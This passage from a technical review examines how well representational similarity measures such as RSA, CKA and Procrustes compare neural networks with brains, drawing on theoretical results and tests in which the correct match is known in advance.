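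Braun and colleagues tested how the classes affect standard scores by letting simulated networks move randomly among the optimal weights of each class. They then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. Prediction accuracy depended more on the classes of the two networks than on whether they computed the same function. Task-agnostic networks predicted other networks well even when the functions differed, while task-specific networks predicted task-agnostic ones poorly even when the function was the same. Much of this is because the test used only four stimuli. With so few, a task-agnostic layer can vary in enough directions to fit any target, whereas the task-specific layers varied in only two, one per output.

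RSA scores that involved a task-agnostic network varied unpredictably as its weights changed, but scores between task-specific networks stayed constant. The two task-specific classes have different similarity matrices, however, so a network from one class could still match a network from the other imperfectly, even when both compute the same function.

### Noise in the weights

Separately trained networks often have similar hidden layers, which is surprising if almost any hidden layer can solve a task. One possible explanation is that task-specific representations have a practical advantage. Braun and colleagues examined three possible advantages.

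Requiring a network to generalize does not determine its hidden layer, because its error on new stimuli depends only on the combined map AB, which many different hidden layers can implement. Requiring robustness to input noise doesn't either. Random noise in the inputs adds an error that also depends only on AB, in proportion to its size, so the most robust networks are the least-squares solutions, and their hidden layers are still almost arbitrary.

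Noise in the weights has a different effect because it depends on how the network divides the work between its layers. The activity of a hidden unit multiplies any error in its readout weights, and the readout weights multiply any error in the weights of the first layer. If the noise is independent, and its variances in the two layers are suitably scaled, the expected extra error is a constant plus a multiple of

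‖X‖² + ‖B‖²

The minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this sum, so they are the most robust to weight noise. They also all have the same similarity matrix. Suppose a network has to output the square from the four-point example. The sum can be as low as 8 if the network's hidden responses also form a square, but it is at least 13.3 if they form the rectangle, whatever the rectangle's size.

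This result is the best defense of similarity analysis. Defenders can concede that function alone doesn't determine representation, but argue that real systems must also tolerate small errors in their connections. Biological synapses fluctuate, and many ways of training artificial networks favor small weights. If a brain and a network are both close to the most robust solution for their tasks, a difference between their similarity matrices is evidence that their outputs differ, and a match is evidence that their outputs have the same geometry.

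The reply assumes that both systems have been under this pressure, which Braun and colleagues describe as a bias, not a general principle. Their theorem also assumes that all the weights in a layer are equally noisy. If strong synapses fluctuate more than weak ones, the penalty has a different form and may favor a different geometry.

The team used simulations to test whether the results extend to nonlinear networks. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, using the ReLU rule, which sets negative responses to zero. In one network, they changed the hidden responses to 1,024 of the images until the responses together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. The hidden responses of nonlinear networks can therefore also vary greatly while the predicted labels stay the same.

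For the noise tests, they altered trained networks in four ways that leave the output for every training image exactly the same:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant
- adding units with no outgoing weights
- duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights
- changing the weights on input directions that never vary in the training images

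The first three changes made the networks more sensitive to weight noise. Duplication did the least harm, because the noise in the copies partly averages out. The fourth change made the networks more sensitive only to input noise. These results agree with the linear theory, but they show only that trained networks are more robust than some altered versions of themselves. Nobody has fully described the optimal weights of nonlinear networks, so the simulations don't establish that the most robust nonlinear network has a unique similarity matrix.

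### What training selects

Even without noisy weights, the training procedure could lead different networks to the same representation. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each small batch of examples. To a first approximation, this has the same effect as adding a penalty on the size of the gradients. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that in linear networks of any depth, almost all optimal weights give different representations, but the penalty selects just one, up to rotation and overall scale. In a two-layer network with equal, independent noise in each target output, the penalty is a weighted sum of ‖X‖² and ‖B‖², so it favors the same geometry as noise in the weights.

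*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), which first stated the theorem, also tested it by training two deep linear networks on digit images altered by different random transformations. The networks' representations became perfectly aligned for every pair of layers.

The theorem applies to networks that receive different linear transformations of the same inputs and learn the same target outputs. If the targets are also transformed differently, the representations generally differ, and brains and artificial networks seldom have identical targets. The result also fails under weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, because the hidden layers then depend on how the inputs were transformed.

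In practice, two networks rarely compute exactly the same function. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that output probabilities, including image classifiers and language models. These models assign a vector to each possible label or word, and compute the probabilities from the inner products between these vectors and the final hidden layer's responses. If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, an earlier theorem guarantees that their final-layer responses are related by an invertible linear map, provided the vectors and responses are varied enough.

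Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. They construct a model in which the responses to each category form a cluster near that category's vector, then build a second model by rearranging the clusters and their vectors together. As the vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the right label, so which wrong labels are nearby hardly affects the probabilities. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the models' final layers stayed at about 0.001.

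Something similar happened in real image classifiers with only two units in their final layer. In one classifier, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another it lay between those for cars and horses. The two classifiers had almost equal errors on test images, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The divergence between their probabilities was about 1.1, so their functions were not nearly equal. This pair therefore shows only that classifiers can perform almost equally well with different representations. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

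### A ring of four neurons

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a simple nonlinear network that can represent the same stimuli equally well with different similarity matrices. The stimuli are angles around a circle. Four neurons have preferred angles of φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the difference between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred angle, or zero if that cosine is negative.

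For φ between 0° and 90°, the responses to stimuli at 0° and 90° are

0°: (cos φ, 0, 0, sin φ)

90°: (sin φ, cos φ, 0, 0)

Only the first neuron responds to both stimuli, so the inner product of the two response patterns is sin φ cos φ. Both patterns have length 1, so this is also the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when φ is 0° and rises to 1/2 when φ is 45°. The same pair of stimuli can therefore have perpendicular or substantially overlapping responses, depending only on where the neurons' preferred angles start.

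This starting point does not affect how well a decoder can recover the stimulus. A decoder can represent each neuron's response as an arrow in the neuron's preferred direction, with a length equal to the response, and add the arrows. If φ is 30° and the stimulus is at 0°, the arrows are 0.87 long at 30° and 0.5 long at −60°, and their sum has length 1 and points to 0°. This recovers every stimulus exactly for any φ, as long as the decoder's arrows shift with the neurons' preferred directions.

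With stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the CKA between a ring with φ = 0° and one with φ = 45° is √(2/3), or about 0.82. RSA with Spearman's correlation might miss the difference, because the order of the distances is the same for every φ strictly between 0° and 90°. The four pairs of neighboring stimuli are equally far apart, and the two opposite pairs are farther apart. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the choice of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect.

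They also give a general condition for when this ambiguity occurs. Let h(x) be the response to stimulus x, and let g be a symmetry of the stimuli, such as a rotation of the circle. Shifting the neurons' preferences by g changes the response to h(g⁻¹x). The similarity matrix for all possible stimuli stays the same if and only if some rotation or reflection O of the response space satisfies

h(g⁻¹x) = O h(x) for every stimulus x

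O can depend on g, but it must be the same for all stimuli. The ring fails this condition because its neurons' responses are cut off at zero, so shifting φ changes which neurons respond to each stimulus. Without the cutoff, the inner product of the responses to two stimuli would be twice the cosine of the angle between the stimuli for any φ.

The shift is harmless only if no angle is special in the stimuli, the task or the measure of error. If some angles have a special meaning in the task, as when an animal has to tell upright objects from tilted ones, some values of φ may be better than others, and the task can determine φ. Noise in the responses doesn't resolve the ambiguity if it depends on the stimulus only through the neurons' average responses, as in the usual models of random spiking.

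Robustness to weight noise, which resolved the ambiguity in linear networks, does not determine φ here. Shifting φ amounts to rotating the whole circle, and independent Gaussian noise of equal size in a layer's weights has the same statistics after a rotation. With evenly distributed stimuli, the expected error is therefore the same for every φ. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained such networks with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay. φ never converged to one value, and the similarity matrices continued to drift during training. Experimenters have also seen similarity matrices change over time in animal cortex, and this result means such changes need not indicate a change in function.

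Real populations have many more than four neurons, and the ambiguity shrinks as the number grows. If n neurons have the same broad tuning and n is a multiple of 4, the cosine for two stimuli 90° apart varies over a range of

(2/n) tan(π/n)

The range is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for 16. But if each neuron responds to a narrower range of angles, it takes more neurons to make the effect negligible. Learning can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In some runs with 15 neurons, training grouped them around four preferred directions, and a penalty on total activity silenced all but four of the neurons.

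The effect also appeared when the researchers trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated images of a single handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, CKA fell steadily as the difference in φ grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The accuracy of the reproductions had no clear relationship with φ. This is good evidence that the effect can occur even when tuning is learned and irregular, though the task was still almost perfectly symmetric. Object recognition usually lacks this symmetry because photographs have a normal upright position, so the result doesn't establish how much φ-like ambiguity affects comparisons between vision networks and visual cortex.

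### What one kind of similarity implies about the other

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give precise definitions of the two kinds of similarity. They start by choosing a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones. For a task z, let H_V(z) be the lowest average error a predictor in V can reach without seeing any responses, and H_V(z | X) the lowest it can reach from the responses X. The error is cross-entropy, the usual training error for classifiers. The usable information is the improvement:

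usable information in X about z = H_V(z) − H_V(z | X)

Two systems are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task to what the other provides. They are representationally similar if neither adds usable information about the stimulus. In practice, Almudévar and Ortega measure representational similarity by finding how much of each system's variance a permitted map can predict from the other, and taking the lower value. For the square and the rectangle, the score is 1 if all linear maps are permitted, but 0.8 if only rotations with uniform scaling are. So whether two representations count as the same depends on which maps the readout can use.

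Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the stimulus, provided that applying two permitted maps in sequence also counts as a permitted map. For example, if a linear map converts representation X into representation Y without loss, then applying that map followed by any linear readout of Y gives an equally good linear readout of X. So if one system supports such a task better than the other, the two can't be representationally similar.

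Two systems can perform the same task without having the same representation, because the task may need only part of what each system represents. Two networks could both separate animals from vehicles while only one of them represents the object's position. Functional similarity on a detailed task does imply similarity on a coarser version of it, so two systems that are equally informative about breeds of dog are also equally informative about whether the animal is a dog.

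If V is linear, the two rings satisfy one definition but not the other. A linear decoder recovers the stimulus perfectly from a ring with φ = 0° and from one with φ = 45°, so the two are functionally similar for that task. But no linear map converts one ring's responses into the other's for the whole circle. A more flexible map could convert them by first recovering the angle and then computing the other ring's responses from it.

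In this account, "functional" refers to what a readout could extract, which may differ from what the system does. Two networks with identical hidden layers are functionally similar by this definition even if their output layers perform opposite tasks. A perfect match between a network and a brain area would therefore show that the same information is available to the same kind of readout in both, but not that the rest of the brain uses it as the network does.

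Almudévar and Ortega tested the account on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks. They used stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, and measured how much of the second network's accuracy remained. Stitching often worked better in one direction than in the other, so success in one direction doesn't establish functional similarity. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance that a pair kept over 95% of its accuracy also approached 1, but many pairs with low similarity kept their accuracy too.

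In the fully connected networks, the score based on rotation and scaling accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% of the variation in RSA. However, the theorem covers only perfect similarity, and scores between brains and networks are usually far from perfect. Two systems with a CKA of 0.6 may or may not support a given task equally well.

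## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

A CKA of 0.6 between a network and a brain area is hard to interpret, because nobody has an independent way to tell how alike the two are. Researchers can instead replace the brain with a system they understand, usually another artificial network, and check whether the candidate that matches it gets the highest score. Unlike in an animal experiment, the activity has no noise and researchers can read out every unit, so a measure that fails this test is unlikely to do better on a brain.

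### Matching layers and deleting components

Kornblith and colleagues ran an early test of this kind when they proposed CKA. They trained ten convolutional networks to classify small photographs, using the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. Guessing would be right about one time in ten. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, and linear regression 45.4%. CCA was correct 1.4% of the time when they averaged the canonical correlations and 10.6% when they averaged the squares. The two modified versions of CCA were correct 10–15% of the time.

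Every measure passed, including those that had failed before, when the team repeated the test on Transformers, whose layers all have the same width. One version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA on a problem where they could check the answer another way. They built a network eight times deeper than usual by repeating its layers, and CKA indicated that more than half of the layers had nearly the same representation as the last one. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer. The classifiers' accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network, so the later layers added very little.

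In the layer test, differences between random starts count as unimportant. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, wanted measures to meet a firmer standard, responding to changes that affect what a network can do and ignoring changes that don't. They compared copies of the language model BERT that had started from different random weights. According to projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of two copies differed more than the seventh layer and any other layer within one copy. CKA did not have this problem.

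CKA did badly on a second test, in which the researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the usual distance between two copies of the network. CKA didn't detect the change until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier that judged whether sentences were positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance detected the change when about 85% of the components were gone and the classifier's accuracy was still 70%. Projection-weighted CCA detected it at 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

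Ding and colleagues then measured how closely each distance tracked losses of accuracy across thousands of representations. Procrustes distance usually did nearly as well as the best measure, while CKA and projection-weighted CCA each did well on some tests and poorly on others. One test used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. The copies did about equally well on familiar kinds of sentences, but their accuracy on a set designed to be tricky ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances between the copies' responses to the familiar sentences correlated with these differences in accuracy, at 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, which suggested that the differences between random seeds are more than noise. On the hardest tests, such as predicting how well image classifiers cope with noisy pictures,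 no measure's correlation was above 0.25.

A CKA score can also change greatly while a network's behavior stays almost the same. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* by altering a network's representations. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the team could choose CKA values for several layers in advance and then produce them.

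CKA can fall almost to zero when only one response changes. If one point in a copy of the responses to M stimuli is moved very far from the others, it dominates the copy's similarity matrix, and CKA between the original and the copy falls to about √γ/M, where γ is the participation ratio of the original responses. With 1,000 stimuli and a participation ratio of 48, CKA is 0.007, although 999 responses are unchanged. If the point moved directly away from a classifier's boundary, the classifier still gives every stimulus the same label as before. The Procrustes cosine would also fall, to about 0.03, so this weakness is not specific to CKA.

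### A known network in place of the brain

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) asked whether the usual comparisons would identify the right model of the brain if it were among the candidates. They had noticed that very different vision networks get nearly the same scores against real recordings. On Brain-Score's regression benchmarks, the standard deviation of scores across networks was below 0.03 for V2, V4 and IT. Scores varied more only for V1, because networks with a front end designed to mimic V1 did clearly better. Either the networks are about equally good models of the later areas, or the method can't distinguish them.

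The team tested this with six networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional and feedforward, so activity passes through them in one direction. CORnet-S is recurrent, so some of its activity feeds back into earlier steps. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which combines information from different parts of an image using a mechanism called attention, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 does so with fully connected layers. Each network was used in turn as the target, in place of the brain, and all six were candidates. The correct candidate had the same architecture as the target but different random initial weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where it was an identical copy.

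Han and colleagues presented 3,200 pictures of objects from Brain-Score and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. They estimate that electrodes in monkeys reach a much smaller share of the neurons, equivalent to between 1 and 200 units per layer.

For the regression test, they compressed each candidate layer into 6,862 random combinations of its units, fitted a ridge regression to every target unit, and took the median correlation on images left out of the fit. The correct candidate usually had the highest median, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a network with the wrong architecture did better. The recurrent CORnet-S was the best match for some layers of ResNet18, which is feedforward. Anyone who got this result for a brain area might conclude that the area relies on recurrent connections. Kar and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2019 when they argued that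 recurrence matters in the visual pathway, partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better.

CKA did better. It was highest for the correct candidate with every target, although some wrong candidates came close. The margins were larger when the team used every unit in the target layers instead of 3,000, so recording from more neurons should make such comparisons more reliable.

To compare these margins across conditions, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

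identifiability index = (score of the correct candidate − mean score of the others) / (score of the correct candidate + mean score of the others)

If the correct candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. An index of 0 means that the correct candidate's score equals the average of the wrong ones. Because the index uses an average, it can be positive even when one wrong candidate scores higher than the correct one.

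The index was generally higher for deeper layers and depended heavily on the images. The team compared four sets: the 3,200 object pictures, 3,000 photographs from ImageNet (on which all the networks had trained), 3,000 pictures gathered from the web, and 135 images of textures and noise that Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2. The textures gave the lowest index for every target, even in early layers, which are supposed to correspond to V1 and V2. The web pictures gave an index at least as high as the ImageNet photographs did, so the stimuli need not come from the training set.

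Han and colleagues conclude that experimenters should use more natural images, but the texture set was also more than 20 times smaller than the others, which could produce the same result. The team used the ordinary form of CKA, which is biased upward when there are few stimuli. For two unrelated layers with a participation ratio of 48, it would average about 0.26 with 135 images and 0.02 with 3,000. This bias raises the wrong candidates' scores more than the correct one's, which lowers the index. Regressions are also less accurate for every candidate when they are fitted to only about a hundred images. A test with 135 natural photographs would help separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of their content.

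In practice, no candidate will match the brain in every detail, and researchers want to answer broad questions, such as whether the brain uses something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, none of which was among the candidates. With CKA, the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly for one layer of VGG13 and seven layers of ResNet34, both convolutional, and seven layers of the transformer ViT-L/16. With regression, they did not differ significantly for three, six and one layers, respectively. Even where the averages differed, the groups overlapped in almost every layer, so a researcher who tried only one network of each type could easily get the wrong answer.

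The team also found that AlexNet predicts recordings from monkeys about as well as it predicts another AlexNet. Regression scores against the brain may therefore already be close to their maximum, in which case a better model could score only slightly higher. This comparison is only rough, however, because the two scores come from different regression procedures and different kinds of unit.

A candidate network has to share its target's initial weight size as well as its architecture. Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, controlled the size of the initial random weights in pairs of networks. Linear networks that had learned the same task could have similar or different similarity matrices, depending only on that size. Among wide networks that had learned one of two different tasks, those with small initial weights looked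 different, as they should, but those with large initial weights looked alike. Large initial weights let a wide network solve a task without reorganizing its hidden layer much, so the layer mostly reflects the inputs. This is a practical version of the distinction that Braun and colleagues drew between task-specific and task-agnostic solutions. When a neuroscientist finds a poor match, the cause may be the candidate's initial weights, even if it was trained on the right task.

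### Shared behavior or shared origin

Han and colleagues counted an answer as right if it identified the architecture. But networks with different architectures can behave alike, and someone who wants to know what a brain area does may care more about behavior.

Bo and colleagues compared the two standards using 19 vision models, including some untrained ones, and 20 sets of images. They measured behavior by training a linear classifier on each model's activity and comparing the classifiers' answers, including which images they got wrong and which categories they confused. They used a statistic called d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well a score separates two groups of models. It is the average similarity within groups minus the average similarity between groups, divided by the typical spread of the similarities. For example, if the average is 0.8 within groups and 0.6 between groups, and both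 spreads are 0.1, d′ is 2.

Behavior separated trained from untrained models easily, with a d′ of at least 1.68 for every behavioral comparison. It hardly separated convolutional networks from transformers, where the best d′ was 0.61. Among the similarity measures, Procrustes separated trained from untrained models very well (3.73), while CCA (0.57) and linear regression (0.55) did so poorly. Soft matching, which pairs individual units of one network with individual units of the other, separated architectures best (1.61). It is therefore a good choice for identifying a network's architecture, but the differences it detects had little effect on these networks' behavior.

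Bo and colleagues also correlated each measure's similarity scores between models with the similarity of the models' behavior. Procrustes, CKA and RSA had the highest correlations. Some of this agreement is probably easy to get, because a measure that only separates trained from untrained models would also correlate with behavior. The behavioral test also depends on linear classifiers, and geometric scores such as CKA are themselves comparisons of linear readouts. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of readout could give different results.

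*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tested how well measures separate families of models. It grouped 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet, by architecture and by whether the training had used labels. RSA and linear CKA separated the families best. Among measures that fit a mapping from one model to another, separation got worse as the mapping became more flexible: d′ was 3.59 for soft matching, 2.96 for rotations and 2.09 for unrestricted linear regression.

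The table compares these results with those of the original layer test. A dash means the study did not report that measure for the test.

| Measure | Corresponding layer found (Kornblith and colleagues) | Correlation with behavior (Bo and colleagues) | Separation of model families, d′ (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | – | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 0.66 | 3.91 |
| Procrustes | – | 0.70 | 2.96 |
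| Linear regression | 45.4% | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| CCA and its variants | 1.4–15.1% | 0.22 | 1.02–1.55 |

Physiologists rely on regression, but it does much worse than the geometric measures on all three standards. It can still show that a network contains what a brain area contains, but it provides only weak evidence that the network is more like the brain than competing networks are.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on real brains, where the right answer came from anatomy. They used scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, and checked whether a visual area in one person was more similar to the same area in another person than to different areas. The stricter measures again separated the areas better than regression did. They left out the CCA variants because the areas had so many voxels relative to the number of photographs that CCA's scores were inflated.

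They also combined the measures by turning each one's similarities into a network of links between models, then repeatedly updating each network using the others, so that links supported by several measures became stronger. This raised d′ to 12.4 for the model families and 21.5 for the brain areas. In the combined result, models trained without labels grouped together regardless of architecture. The measures seem to contain complementary information, since averaging them worked much less well. But the updating step also pulls neighboring models closer together, which reduces the spread in the denominator of d′, so part of the improvement may come from the procedure itself.

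### Data built to score well

One can also construct data that get a high score and examine what they contain, rather than test scores on existing networks. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise one similarity score against neural recordings from monkeys. At each step, they checked how accurately a linear decoder could read task variables from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey was supposed to judge color or motion. They considered a score good once the decoder's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real recordings.

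No single threshold worked for every measure and dataset. For one set of recordings from prefrontal cortex, the six measures reached this point at scores ranging from below 0.5 to almost 1. A Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough for those recordings, but another dataset, from a similar task, required more than 0.8. In the second dataset, artificial data with a CKA close to 1 still did not encode the task as well as the monkeys' neurons did.

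The researchers traced this to the order in which the artificial data acquired the principal components of the recordings. The strongest component came first with every measure. Weaker components appeared early when the researchers optimized Procrustes, but with CKA they appeared only once the score was very high.

Suppose 90% of a brain area's variance lies along one direction and 10% along another, and the task variable affects only the second. A model that reproduces the first direction perfectly and lacks the second has a CKA of 0.9/√(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.99. Its Procrustes cosine is √0.9, or 0.95. Cloos and colleagues converted this cosine to an angle and rescaled it so that 1 means a perfect match, which gives 0.80. The model contains nothing about the task, but only the 0.80 is low enough to suggest a problem. Part of the apparent advantage of Procrustes comes from the rescaling, since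 the same conversion would turn the CKA of 0.99 into 0.93.

When the team optimized two scores together, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA in the dataset they tested, but not the reverse.

No one would propose optimized noise as a model, and a network that has learned the monkeys' task must encode the task somewhere. The experiment therefore can't show how often high scores mislead in practice. Cloos and colleagues also compared the recordings with recurrent networks trained on the task. Which networks scored as most like the brain depended on the measure, and so did whether the networks scored better than baselines made from altered copies of the recordings.

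### Which stimuli enter the comparison

The tests so far mostly vary the measure and keep the stimuli fixed. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) does the reverse, using vowels. Vowels differ mainly in the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which researchers can measure from a recording. The frequencies of these resonances give each vowel a position in a plane, and the distances between vowels in that plane are a reference that does not depend on any model.

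The two researchers used recordings in 15 languages to compare this reference with 27 representations, including trained speech models, simple spectral descriptions of the sound, and untrained networks. They scored each comparison with RSA after averaging all the examples of each vowel. The median score was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for the spectral descriptions, 0.50 for the untrained networks, and 0.33 for a model trained only on images. A paper might report the trained models' lead over the spectral descriptions as a finding.

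But the lead depended on which vowels they compared. They counted 28 vowels in English, including diphthongs, and drew random sets of five. The trained models' lead was 0.0545, but it differed by 0.146 on average between two such sets. When they restricted the draws to sets as spread out as the vowels of real languages, the difference shrank by a fifth but was still about twice the lead. The number of vowels hardly mattered, since the average lead changed by only 0.005 between sets of five and the full 28.

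The scores also depended on how finely the sounds were grouped. Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 broader categories raised the scores by 0.077 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03. Coarse categories therefore make weak models look better relative to strong ones. Studies that average brain responses over object categories also have to choose how broad to make them.

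The figure of 0.146 comes from the smallest sets, where RSA is least stable. Five vowels have only ten distances between them, so a few changes in rank can move the correlation a lot. Rankings of models were more robust than the size of the lead. With two different sets of 14 vowels, the rankings of the 27 representations correlated at 0.93. With sets of five, they correlated at 0.54, and at only 0.31 among the 16 representations left after removing the untrained networks and other controls. Some languages in the study, such as Spanish, have only about five vowels. Rankings of languages by how well models represented them were unreliable even with each language's full set of vowels. They correlated at only 0.43 to 0.79 when the researchers changed either the type of distance or the minimum length of the vowels included.

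RSA, CKA and Procrustes gave similar rankings of all 27 representations, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Much of that agreement came from the easy contrast between trained models and controls. Without the controls, the correlations for the remaining 16 were 0.78 to 0.91. The study also found that reporting each model's best layer, when the baseline has only one layer, accounted for 46% of the reported margin.

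Khaous and Wisniewski argue from these results that the choice of stimuli matters more than the choice of measure. This is well supported for the size of a difference between models, at least for English vowels. The claim is less clear for other stimuli, and it depends on treating the acoustic arrangement as the right answer. A good speech model might depart from that arrangement, for instance by moving two vowels closer together because they mean the same thing to listeners. The researchers say only that the acoustic reference tests one measurable property of speech.

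### A simulated fish with a known circuit

Even with well-chosen stimuli, a model might predict activity accurately and still get the circuit wrong. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested for this problem in a simulated larval zebrafish. The simulation has a body, eyes, and a circuit based on zebrafish anatomy that turns the fish to follow moving patterns. The researchers know every connection in this circuit. They recorded 36 units while the two eyes saw four combinations of inward and outward motion, used three combinations to build and test models, and held out the fourth.

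Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote candidate models as computer code, and a search procedure kept refining the ones with the lowest error. The best model was almost ten times more accurate than standard forecasting methods on new recordings of the three familiar combinations, but its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth. The model's internal connections were also wrong. In the real circuit, a group of motion-sensitive neurons gets its input from an earlier stage, but the model predicted these neurons largely from one another's past activity, which worked as long as the stimuli stayed the same.

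The researchers ran the search again with information about which connections exist, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. On the fourth combination, the error in the best model's connections was over 30 times smaller than before, and the model recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition between the two stages. Some of the improvement came directly from the added information, which ruled out connections among the motion-sensitive neurons, but the signs and strengths of the connections were inferred from the activity.

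In another test, Lueckmann and colleagues gave the true circuit only past activity, without the fish's visual input. The circuit predicted worse than a simple average, because without input its activity decayed to rest. Benchmarking models this way would therefore lead researchers to reject the correct one. This could also happen with real data, because recordings often lack some of the signals that drive the neurons.

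The circuit may be harder to recover from real recordings, which are noisy and miss some of what drives the neurons. In the simulation, the researchers could observe every relevant unit without noise. A test on a real animal may be possible, because researchers have recorded activity across the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, and Lueckmann and colleagues expected a wiring diagram of the same fish to follow.

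## Experiments that separate what a network computes from how its activity looks

Researchers can also choose what a network learns, or how its units are organized, and then check whether this affects the similarity scores.

### An easy feature that hides a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The two features were statistically independent and each had its own output, so the last hidden layer had to make both recoverable in the same way, by a weighted sum of its activity. The networks computed both features perfectly on lists that were not used in training.

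To measure how strongly a layer represents a feature, the team predicted every unit's activity from the feature's value and computed the share of the layer's variance that this prediction explained. *Representation biases*, a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The first two principal components separated the lists by the easy feature alone. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while the network was improving on the hard one.

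Shares of variance like these can make a comparison badly misleading. Suppose a network computes an easy feature and a hard one equally well, but 50% of its variance lies along the easy feature's direction, 5% along the hard feature's, and the remaining 45% is spread evenly over 100 others. Its CKA is 0.99 with a network that represents only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature.

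Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA in trained networks. Networks that had learned both features looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy one, and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. The networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other. In another comparison, each network learned either several easy features or several hard ones from the same inputs. The hard-feature networks looked more like the easy-feature networks than like one another.

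Training order partly explains the gap. Networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned earlier end up with more variance. Training the networks on the hard feature before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had more variance.

The rest has to do with how many ways a network can compute a hard feature. In a smaller version of the task, a network decides whether two binary entries differ. Network P has one unit that is active if at least one entry is 1, and another that is active unless both are. Network Q has one unit that is active if only the first entry is 1, and another that is active if only the second is.

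| Entries | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Q | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

A weighted sum gives the right answer in both networks: the sum of the two units in Q, and that sum minus 1 in P. But P responds identically to 01 and 10, while Q responds identically to 00 and 11. No function can convert P's responses into Q's, because P's responses don't show which entry was 1. The CKA between them is 0.2, and RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation gives −1, the lowest possible score. Networks can differ much less in this way when the feature is simply one of the inputs.

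Lampinen and colleagues tested this explanation by predicting the units' activity from every possible combination of the entries that matter for the hard feature. This counts every way of representing the feature, including those of both P and Q. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features at once, but it disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases reversed slightly in favor of the hard feature. Similar biases appeared in convolutional networks and transformers, although some combinations of architecture, training procedure and task reversed them.

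P and Q take different intermediate steps, so a low score between them isn't really a mistake. The high score between a network that computes both features and one that computes only the easy feature is harder to defend. One might also expect a lower score there from the linear theory described earlier, in which the solutions most robust to weight noise give equally strong outputs equal variance in the hidden layer.

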